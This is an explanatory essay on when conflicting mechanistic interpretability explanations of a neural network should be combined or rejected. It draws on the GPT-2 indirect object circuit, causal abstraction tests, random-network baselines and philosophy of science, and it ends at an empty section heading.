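# When to combine and when to reject conflicting mechanistic explanations of an AI model

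## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and how two can disagree

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that method by studying the network's internals. A mechanistic explanation describes how a behaviour arises from the parts of a system and their causal interactions.

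Researchers who study the same behaviour in the same network often explain it differently, even though they don't lack data. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, anyone with a copy of the network has every low-level causal fact about it, and can measure and change each number inside it exactly. But a list of multiplications doesn't help a person understand the network, so every useful explanation leaves out most of the facts. Researchers differ over which facts to leave out, how to group the rest and which experiments to run. Some of the resulting explanations contradict each other, and others only appear to. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from an example.

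### A network and one of its circuits

The example is the indirect object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, sentences with the last word missing. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 small.

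GPT-2 small turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, while its weights stay fixed after training. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues tracked the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

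A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, and they interpret it as carrying out three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Duplicate Token Heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" into the output. But the circuit also contains two Negative Name Mover Heads that make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Their explanation also covers only the attention heads, although the network fails the task if all MLPs after the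 first layer are knocked out.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. It can mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this name has occurred before", or the internal unit or direction that represents that property. A direction is a weighted combination of activations. If two teams report different features, they may disagree about what the network represents, or they may have found the same property in different activations.

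### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name belongs in that spot.

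They then ablated every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.1, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the network's performance. That percentage is a measure of faithfulness: how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does. Others compute it differently. Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full network − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

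Mueller and colleagues complain that definitions of faithfulness are often ad hoc and that the word covers two goals. Some researchers want a circuit to include only the components that help the network do the task. Others want it to include every component that affects the result, even those that hurt performance. The Negative Name Mover Heads belong only in the second kind of circuit, so two researchers could draw different circuits while agreeing on the facts.

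Ablating a component can also have little effect even if the component contributes to the output of the intact network. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying.

Even a perfect faithfulness score of this kind would measure only final answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match those inside the network. A circuit might give the right name without following the three-step recipe.

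### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers test the steps with interchange interventions. They replace an internal activation with the one the network has on a different input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose the S-Inhibition Heads carry the message "avoid John". If a researcher runs the network on the original sentence but gives those heads the activations they have when Mary is the repeated name, the message should become "avoid Mary" and the network should answer "John".

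Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on all four S-Inhibition Heads. They also used it to determine whether the heads pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared, which the recipe doesn't specify. They could reverse either signal or both by choosing which sentence supplied the new activations. The sentences below show the swaps for the Mary and John case.

| Sentence supplying the activations | What it reverses | Measured logit difference | Formula |
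|---|---|---|---|
| the original sentence | nothing | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave a drink to" | position | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave a drink to" | name | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave a drink to" | both | −3.16 | −3.30 |

With both signals reversed, the network preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The last column comes from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results: 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal is +1 if original and −1 if reversed. Its average error is 7% of the original logit difference. So the heads carry both signals, and position matters more than twice as much as name, which counting right answers on ordinary sentences could not have shown.

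Researchers usually sum up such experiments in one number, the interchange intervention accuracy. They write the explanation as an algorithm with named variables and pair each variable with some activations. For each pair of inputs they make the same swap twice, once in the algorithm and once in the network. The accuracy is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If they agree on 90 swaps out of 100, it is 0.9. (For the indirect object task Mueller and colleagues measure the error in the predicted logit difference instead, since their algorithm outputs a number.)

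If the outputs agree on every swap, interventions on the algorithm match the corresponding interventions on the network. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, which means it is a coarser description of the same causal process. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to get from the network to the algorithm: ignoring some activations, grouping others into single variables, and merging many numerical values into a few, such as "true" and "false". They built a small network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Four of its neurons represent "the first pair matches" and four others represent "the second pair matches", and every swap gives the same output in the network as in the algorithm.

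*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls perfect abstraction unlikely for networks that have learned complex tasks, so researchers report the share of swaps whose results match the explanation's prediction. That share also depends on which swaps they choose, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which ones to try. Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a "carry the one" variable in the language model Llama-3.1 8B as it added two-digit numbers. They seemed to find it in the middle layers when they used input pairs that differed only in the carry, but the same test failed completely with random pairs. In the first set of pairs, the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together, so the researchers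 had probably found the tens digit instead.

### Algorithm, place and units

Philosophers of science developed the idea of a mechanism largely with biology and neuroscience in mind. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes Stuart Glennan's minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Because the definition ties a mechanism to a phenomenon, explanations of two different behaviours do not compete. The definition does not require compact parts with clear edges, and it allows mechanisms inside mechanisms. For example, one explanation can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step, while another uses ion channels to explain the firing itself. Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic.

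Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, distinguishes the mechanism in the world from someone's representation of it, a distinction that philosophers often blur. A network's weights are neither right nor wrong, but a researcher's explanation of the network can be wrong, partial or coarse. Two quite different explanations can therefore both be accurate about the same mechanism.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a neural network into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. Both parts are necessary. The three-step algorithm alone would fit any system that solves the task, including a person, and a list of 26 heads alone does not explain what the heads do. Explanations can differ in either part or in the units they use, and the S-Inhibition Heads provide an example of each.

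Two researchers might disagree about the algorithm, one holding that these heads pass on only the repeated name and the other that they pass on only its position. These accounts predict different results when a swap reverses only the position. If the heads passed on only the name, this swap should change nothing, but the network switched to "John".

Two explanations can agree fully on the algorithm and still disagree about where the model carries it out. Mueller and colleagues adopted the two signals as variables and tried to assign each to some subset of the four heads. Position fitted best on three heads, with an error of 2.45. For the name, one head alone gave an error of 2.82 and another gave 2.80, too close to give much reason to choose between them. They assigned the name to the head with the 2.82 error and position to the other three.

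That comparison used whole heads as units. When Mueller and colleagues instead used directions within the heads' outputs, the errors fell to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. An explanation in terms of directions may only be a more detailed version of one in terms of heads, even though the two look different. Researchers still disagree about whether heads, single neurons or learned features make the best units, and Geiger and colleagues want experiments to decide this case by case.

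### The possible verdicts

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues call them incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but still name different algorithms or different places in the model. Comparing two explanations can lead to one of four verdicts.

- Keep both, for different purposes. A list of heads suits a researcher who wants to know what to ablate, and the two-signal formula suits one who wants to predict the logit difference. Each still has to pass its own tests.
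- Join them. The name-only and position-only accounts are each false as a complete story, but their sum predicts the measurements well. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* applies the same idea to whole algorithms.
- Reject one or both. The claim to have located a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B fell to a better choice of inputs, with no rival explanation needed. The failure of one explanation is also no evidence that its competitor is true.
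- Report that the matter is undecided. Sometimes incompatible explanations satisfy the same tests equally well, a situation known as non-identifiability, and the honest report then names the explanations still standing and the tests that failed to separate them.

Three bodies of work in the philosophy of science help with the choice between combining and rejecting conflicting explanations. Explanatory pluralism holds that one phenomenon can properly have several explanations serving different purposes. In neuroscience, for example, different mathematical versions of the same network property serve different goals, according to *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026). The literature on idealization covers falsehoods that scientists deliberately keep in a model because they simplify or clarify, and so addresses how a useful simplification differs from a mistake. Robustness analysis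 checks whether a result holds across different methods or assumptions, to judge how far to trust it.

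## Checking that the explanations answer the same question

Before researchers can combine two explanations or reject one, they need to know what each one explains. They can start by writing down the behaviour each covers, the inputs on which it should hold, its level of description and its purpose.

Papers often don't fully state which question their explanation answers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. For example, a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, may predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This shows only that the layer contains that information. If another team changes the layer and the model still refuses, it may report that the layer has nothing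 to do with refusal. Both teams' measurements can be correct, because the probe tests for correlation with refusal while the intervention tests for causation.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. People could read about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers had to judge how strongly to interpret words like "encodes", so the figure measures loose wording rather than false findings.

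The purpose of an explanation determines which inputs matter. Some researchers want to judge explanations purely by whether they help with a practical task that stands in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features), which failed when the inputs changed. If someone plans to use an explanation on new kinds of input, those inputs belong in the written description too.

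### Levels of description

The idea that one system needs several levels of description comes largely from work on vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) distinguished four levels: the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms the algorithm uses (such as adders and memories), and the basic components. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Its mathematical definition stays the same whether a digital computer runs a fast serial algorithm or a laser and photographic plates compute it optically, so a description of the transform does not conflict with a description of the laser.

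Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, call the levels "nearly independent". Poggio later recalled that an earlier scheme of his had behaviour at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. The difference also matters for neural networks, because two researchers can agree on a network's behaviour (what it outputs) but disagree about its computation (which problem it solves).

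Marr thought that descriptions at different levels had to fit together. Physicists describe heat without writing an equation for every particle, but they also try to show that the large-scale and small-scale descriptions are consistent. The three-step recipe for the indirect object task and the list of 26 attention heads are related in the same way. Neither replaces the other, because they are at different levels, but it would be evidence against the recipe if no head carried information about the repeated name.

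### What makes two explanations incompatible

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and way of simplifying but differ in the algorithm or its location. Either difference is a disagreement about what the network represents internally and about the causal path from input to output.

In their experiments, they always tried to explain the input-output behaviour of one small trained network. Their simplification strategy was either to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or to start from a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match it. They held the goal and the strategy fixed so that any remaining differences between explanations would be real conflicts, and they found a great many. They also note that papers on circuits seldom state that a behaviour has only one explanation, yet regularly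 write about discovering "the circuit".

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which the goal was left open. Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping activations can switch on pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that researchers could still use the explanation to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once the goals are clear. That seems right for anyone who only wants control, but the objection still stands for anyone who wants to know which pathway the network normally uses, and only an experiment can answer it.

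The definition is hard to apply in practice because "same goal" and "same way of simplifying" are matters of judgement. Two teams can both say they are explaining how a model adds numbers and still have different inputs and experiments in mind. A more exact definition has to list the questions that an explanation should answer.

### The task and its risk

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides such a version. (The title refers to a study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish.) It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers causal questions about a network, and it defines an interpretability task by three things: a distribution of causal questions, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation is its average error on the questions:

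L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

- C is the network together with the distribution of inputs that defines the behaviour.
- q is a question about C, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?"
- μ is the distribution of questions, which gives some of them more weight than others.
- q(C) is the true answer, which researchers find by running the experiment on the network.
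- e is the explanation, and S_e(q) is the answer it predicts.
- D is the size of the error, for example 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they don't.
- E is the average over questions drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the one in the admissible class with the lowest risk. If that risk is still high, the class is unsuitable. For example, there may be no subset of attention heads that explains the behaviour well. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researchers agreed beforehand to ignore.

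The four written items correspond fairly directly to these terms. The behaviour and inputs determine C, the level of description limits the admissible class, and the purpose determines which questions matter and how to measure errors. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers need not use the notation in a paper, but they should be able to name the three parts if asked.

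Researchers who use a standard method have already chosen a task, whether or not they think of it that way.

| Measure | Question | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Simple classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output if everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network | Gap between the output probabilities of circuit and network |
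| Interchange intervention accuracy | What is the output after a swap? | Pairings of an algorithm's variables with activations | 1 for a wrong output, 0 for a right one |

For interchange interventions, the accuracy is exactly 1 minus the risk, so an accuracy of 0.9 is a risk of 0.1. The table also shows that faithfulness and interchange scores measure different things, so a high faithfulness score for a circuit and a poor interchange score for an algorithm don't by themselves show that the two explanations contradict each other, even if both describe the same network.

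### An example with four accounts

Suppose a small network filters email. It sees two facts about each message, whether it contains a link and whether the sender is unknown, and it flags a message only if both are true. The network has two internal units. Four researchers explain how it flags messages:

| Account | Explanation | Inputs | Level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | It flags messages that contain a link | Messages from unknown senders | Overall rule | Predict what it flags |
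| Link and sender | It flags messages that contain a link and come from an unknown sender | All messages | Overall rule | Predict what it flags |
| Separate facts | Unit 1 carries "has a link", unit 2 carries "unknown sender", and the output combines them | All messages | Internal steps | Predict the effect of changing unit 1 |
| Early verdict | Unit 1 already carries the verdict, and the output copies it | All messages | Internal steps | Predict the effect of changing unit 1 |

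The link account and the link-and-sender account are compatible, even though the first ignores the sender. The link account covers only messages from unknown senders, and for those messages only the link matters. Each account has zero risk on its own task, and the two give the same answer for every message that both cover. If the first researcher had meant the link account to cover all messages, it would be wrong about messages with a link from a known sender. With the four types of message equally common, its risk would then be 0.25.

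The separate-facts account and the early-verdict account have the same inputs, level and purpose, so writing these down doesn't help resolve the conflict. Both also predict every ordinary output correctly. Their predictions differ when a researcher runs the network on a message with a link from a known sender, but sets unit 1 to the activation it has when a message with a link comes from an unknown sender. The network should still not flag the message if the separate-facts account is right, because unit 1 carries "has a link" in both cases, but should now flag it if the early-verdict account is right.

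The two accounts predict different outputs for 4 of the 16 ways to pair a message type with a type that supplies the new activation, so their conflict is real and can be settled by experiment. If the network behaves as the separate-facts account predicts in all 16, that account has a risk of 0 and the early-verdict account has a risk of 0.25.

### How far pluralism goes

Explanatory pluralists would not be surprised that both accounts of the overall rule survive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik for the view that the right type of description depends on one's purposes, and concludes that no single explanation of a neural network is the correct one. Philosophers disagree about how much freedom this gives in choosing explanations, but most allow less than that conclusion suggests.

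*Why one model is never enough* (Hochstein, 2017) lists five goals that philosophers associate with explanation: understanding a phenomenon, predicting it, finding general patterns, identifying mechanisms, and gaining control. No single model achieves all of them. For example, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of the nerve impulse leaves out many variables of an earlier model so that scientists can see a pattern common to many nerve cells. Adding the mechanism of one particular cell would lose that generality, and adding everything scientists need to intervene would make the model too complicated to understand.

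Some philosophers count only one goal as explanatory. For Carl Craver, whom Hochstein describes as a monist, that goal is identifying mechanisms. Pluralists, as Hochstein describes them, think the goal that counts depends on the context. Hochstein rejects both positions, arguing that the goals depend on each other. Finding a mechanism is explanatory partly because it helps with control, and finding a pattern partly because it helps with prediction and understanding. On this view, which Hochstein calls holism, only a collection of models explains anything.

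Hochstein and Potochnik disagree about a model that predicts how long a virus should stay inside a bacterium before bursting out. The model calculates which timing would be best for reproduction and leaves out most of the genetics. According to Hochstein, Potochnik holds that biologists need genetic information to know whether the model applies, but that the model explains the timing without it. Hochstein objects that the timing evolved only because certain genetic complications were absent, so their absence is part of the explanation.

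Who is right about the word "explanation" matters little when comparing two accounts of a neural network. Hochstein grants that a doctor can have good reason to prefer a model that helps treat the patient, and Potochnik agrees that what scientists learn from one model can show whether another applies. Both positions therefore give us reason to compare two accounts even if they serve different purposes.

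Sandra Mitchell's integrative pluralism is stricter still. Her paper *Why integrative pluralism?* discusses how insect colonies divide up work. A biologist can model the effect of a single cause, such as genetic differences between workers, by assuming that nothing else interferes. Models of different causes don't contradict each other, because each describes only what its own cause would do alone. But in a real colony the causes act together, so explaining that colony requires combining the models. Mitchell holds that explanations of a specific case do compete, and that honeybees and leaf-cutting ants each have only one true integrated explanation.

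One behaviour of one trained network is much more like the honeybee case than like insect colonies in general. So Mitchell's pluralism supports having many models of what networks might do, but not leaving two accounts of the same behaviour in the same network unreconciled. Mitchell also rejects the view, popular among biologists, that explanations at different levels never compete and can be developed separately. A process at one level can affect a process at another, so a scientist who studies only one level may fail to answer even the questions at that level.

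Mitchell describes three ways to integrate models. Scientists can add up independent effects by a fixed rule, as physicists add forces. They can build a joint model of several factors for a limited domain. Or they can piece together the causes of one concrete case, as in a project on Lake Erie that models nutrients, plankton, mussels and fish together. The formula for the S-Inhibition Heads resembles the first way, since it adds a position signal and a name signal. Addition fails when the parts interact strongly, as in Mitchell's example of the slime mould, whose separate cells join into a single body when food runs out.

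Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) object that integration is neither desirable nor achievable in some parts of biology. If they are right, a researcher should try to integrate two accounts without assuming that it will work.

### The monist reply

A monist about neural networks can object that, whatever purposes the explanations serve, the network runs one computation. Its weights are fixed, and each input determines every activation (leaving aside any randomness), so on this view two true accounts of the network must be compatible.

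This is a convincing argument for consistency, and pluralists can accept it. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, agrees that accounts of the same world must not contradict each other. But she denies that one account must therefore be reducible to another, because every account leaves something out. When modeling how a protein folds, physicists treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but ignore the other molecules in the cell, and biologists include those molecules. The three models can be compatible and informative even if none can be translated into another.

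The claim that a network runs "one computation" is also less clear than it sounds. It is true of the individual multiplications and additions, but mechanistic explanations describe a simpler algorithm, and more than one algorithm might match the same arithmetic. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but points out that finding it requires evidence that singles it out. A monist can require explanations to agree wherever they overlap, but can't assume that all but one must be rejected.

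### Whether fixing the task is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that its definition allows researchers to have different goals while keeping their claims rigorous. Researchers are free to choose the task, but once they have chosen it, finding the best explanation is "an objective inference problem". The email example supports this, since we could accept both accounts of the overall rule because they had different tasks, but could not accept both accounts of unit 1.

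The claim needs a qualification, because the risk formula scores each explanation on one task and does not compare explanations across tasks. Two explanations with different tasks may still answer some of the same questions. If both had zero risk, they would have to agree on those questions, since both would give the network's true answers. But real explanations have errors, and two that each predict 90% of the same yes-or-no outputs correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them. So even when the tasks differ, researchers should compare the predictions on every question that both explanations can answer, which is part of what the monist demands.

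A more serious objection is that researchers can choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not prevent this. It asks researchers to report their choice of task, so that readers can treat a very short list of admissible explanations as an assumption and not a finding. But it also argues that researchers cannot make an explanation uniquely correct by asking fewer questions.

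The argument uses a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose a task covers only ordinary outputs, and ablation sets a node to 0. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both nodes then all have zero risk. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the first two, since A and B are interchangeable.

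We can also ask what happens when a researcher sets either node to 0 or 1. If B is set to 1, the network always outputs 1. The circuit with only A leaves out B and predicts that the output follows the input, which is wrong whenever the input is 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when A is set to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes is correct on every question. If the ordinary output and the four settings have equal weight, each one-node circuit has a risk of 0.2. Dropping the added questions brings back the tie. In general, an explanation that is correct on every question in a list is also correct on any subset of them, so removing questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations.

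This protection applies only to perfect explanations, and explanations of large networks are rarely perfect. Suppose one explanation errs on 10% of trials for the first question and 20% for the second, while another has the opposite error rates. With equal weights, both have a risk of 0.15. A researcher can then make either explanation have the lower risk by choosing which question to drop.

For example, the supposed "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1 8B passed with one choice of input pairs and failed with another. Reporting the task let readers see why the results differed, but the second set of pairs exposed the problem. Reporting a task therefore helps only if someone also tries another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends registering analyses in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a task after seeing the results. An even simpler check, when two explanations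 conflict, is to score each one on the task used to test the other.

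## Testing each explanation on its own

Comparing two explanations shows which one does better, but both may be wrong. Each explanation therefore has to pass tests on its own before researchers treat the two as rivals. If one fails, there may be no conflict left to resolve, and combining it with a sound explanation would only add its errors to the result.

Each test below checks whether the evidence would have looked the same if the explanation were false. For example, a researcher can repeat the analysis on an untrained network, on randomly chosen neurons, or with activations from unrelated inputs.

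### Comparison with random networks

A network with random weights has learned no mechanism for the task, even if it has the same architecture as a trained one. If a method finds a mechanism in it, the finding is a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such false alarms for probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

Some false positives are easy to prevent. In a version of the language model BERT with random weights, many activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. When researchers check hundreds of correlations, some will pass a 5% threshold by luck. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons address this problem. False positives are harder to prevent when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

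To detect these, researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, score each result (by probe accuracy or circuit faithfulness, for example), and compute a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach it. If even one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four random networks match the trained one (5/101 is about 0.0495). The test keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below the threshold however many random networks are used, but using more makes a real difference easier to detect.

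*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks.

| Property | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (1,000 sentences) | BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word (500 sentences) | BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
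| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Even the input embeddings are about 100 standard deviations better | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

Random networks pass on information about which words are in a review, and that may be enough for a sentiment probe to do well. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would overlook this and conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment in every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though not enough to become significant.

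The experiment on places shows why the choice of random network matters. It kept Pythia's trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and randomized only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. So the later layers learned something about geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

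Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. Each tests a different alternative to the explanation. Several take no more compute than one run of the network, so they are practical for large models too.

### Interventions on twelve neurons

Even a successful probe shows only a correlation, so researchers also intervene on the model. In a recent example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran two studies on smaller models to examine how much such a demonstration proves.

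The first used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that had a large effect on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the answer margin (the logit difference between the two options) by 27%. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The effect of the selected neurons carried over to rephrased questions, and the margin still fell by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of how the model recalls capitals.

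Yavuz then gave the same neurons the activations they have on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. Their activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relies on, much as Wang and colleagues suspected when they stopped using zeros in GPT-2 small. The results gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about Paris. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only showed that the selected neurons matter more than others.

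The second study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Qwen3-1.7B then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 10 of 11 cases, Llama-3.2-1B in 10 of 11 and Gemma-3-1B in 8 of 10. Doing the same with random neurons never changed the preference.

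These neurons were more specific than those in the first study. They typically removed 150% to 190% of the margin on their own question, which reversed the preference, but only 9% to 18% on other questions. However, activations from an unrelated two-fact question also removed about 85% to 92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

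A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. For some other questions a single neuron was enough. There were also many questions for which two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Of these, questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip it |
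|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

This rules out the claim that all 12 neurons are necessary for the flip. However, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with an initial margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense because a small change is enough to flip an uncertain answer. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

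### Alignment maps that match anything

Interchange interventions can test a whole algorithm, but researchers first have to decide which activations correspond to which variable. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the list back into activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they train the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

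Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the match means nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
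- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The first three conditions let the map do all the algorithm's work as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activations, the table can list the variable values that the algorithm would compute for that input. Since every output is reachable, the table can also turn swapped values into activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

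The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the indirect object task whose single variable records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. The theorem didn't guarantee this match, because those models can't do the task.

A flexible map can also change where a mechanism seems to be. In a small network trained on the same kind of pair-matching task as the one Geiger and colleagues built by hand, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three. The match for another algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the trained maps were too simple for it.

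Researchers have to restrict the map for the claim to be informative again. The strictest option is to match variables to whole neurons, and a looser one is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. A large non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

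But a linear map is justified only if the network represents the variable linearly, and there is strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests they had learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and weighing accuracy against complexity when there is no good reason to assume linearity.

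Two checks help with any map. The first is to test it on new values. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, so the map had not found a general rule. The second is to compare the trained network's interchange accuracy with that of random networks. If every random network reaches 100%, p is 1 and no trained network can pass.

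*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that researchers could require independent grounds for saying that an activation represents something, beyond its causal role in the proposed algorithm. This would exclude many arbitrary maps, but only if researchers can agree on what counts as independent grounds.

### Patching and dormant pathways

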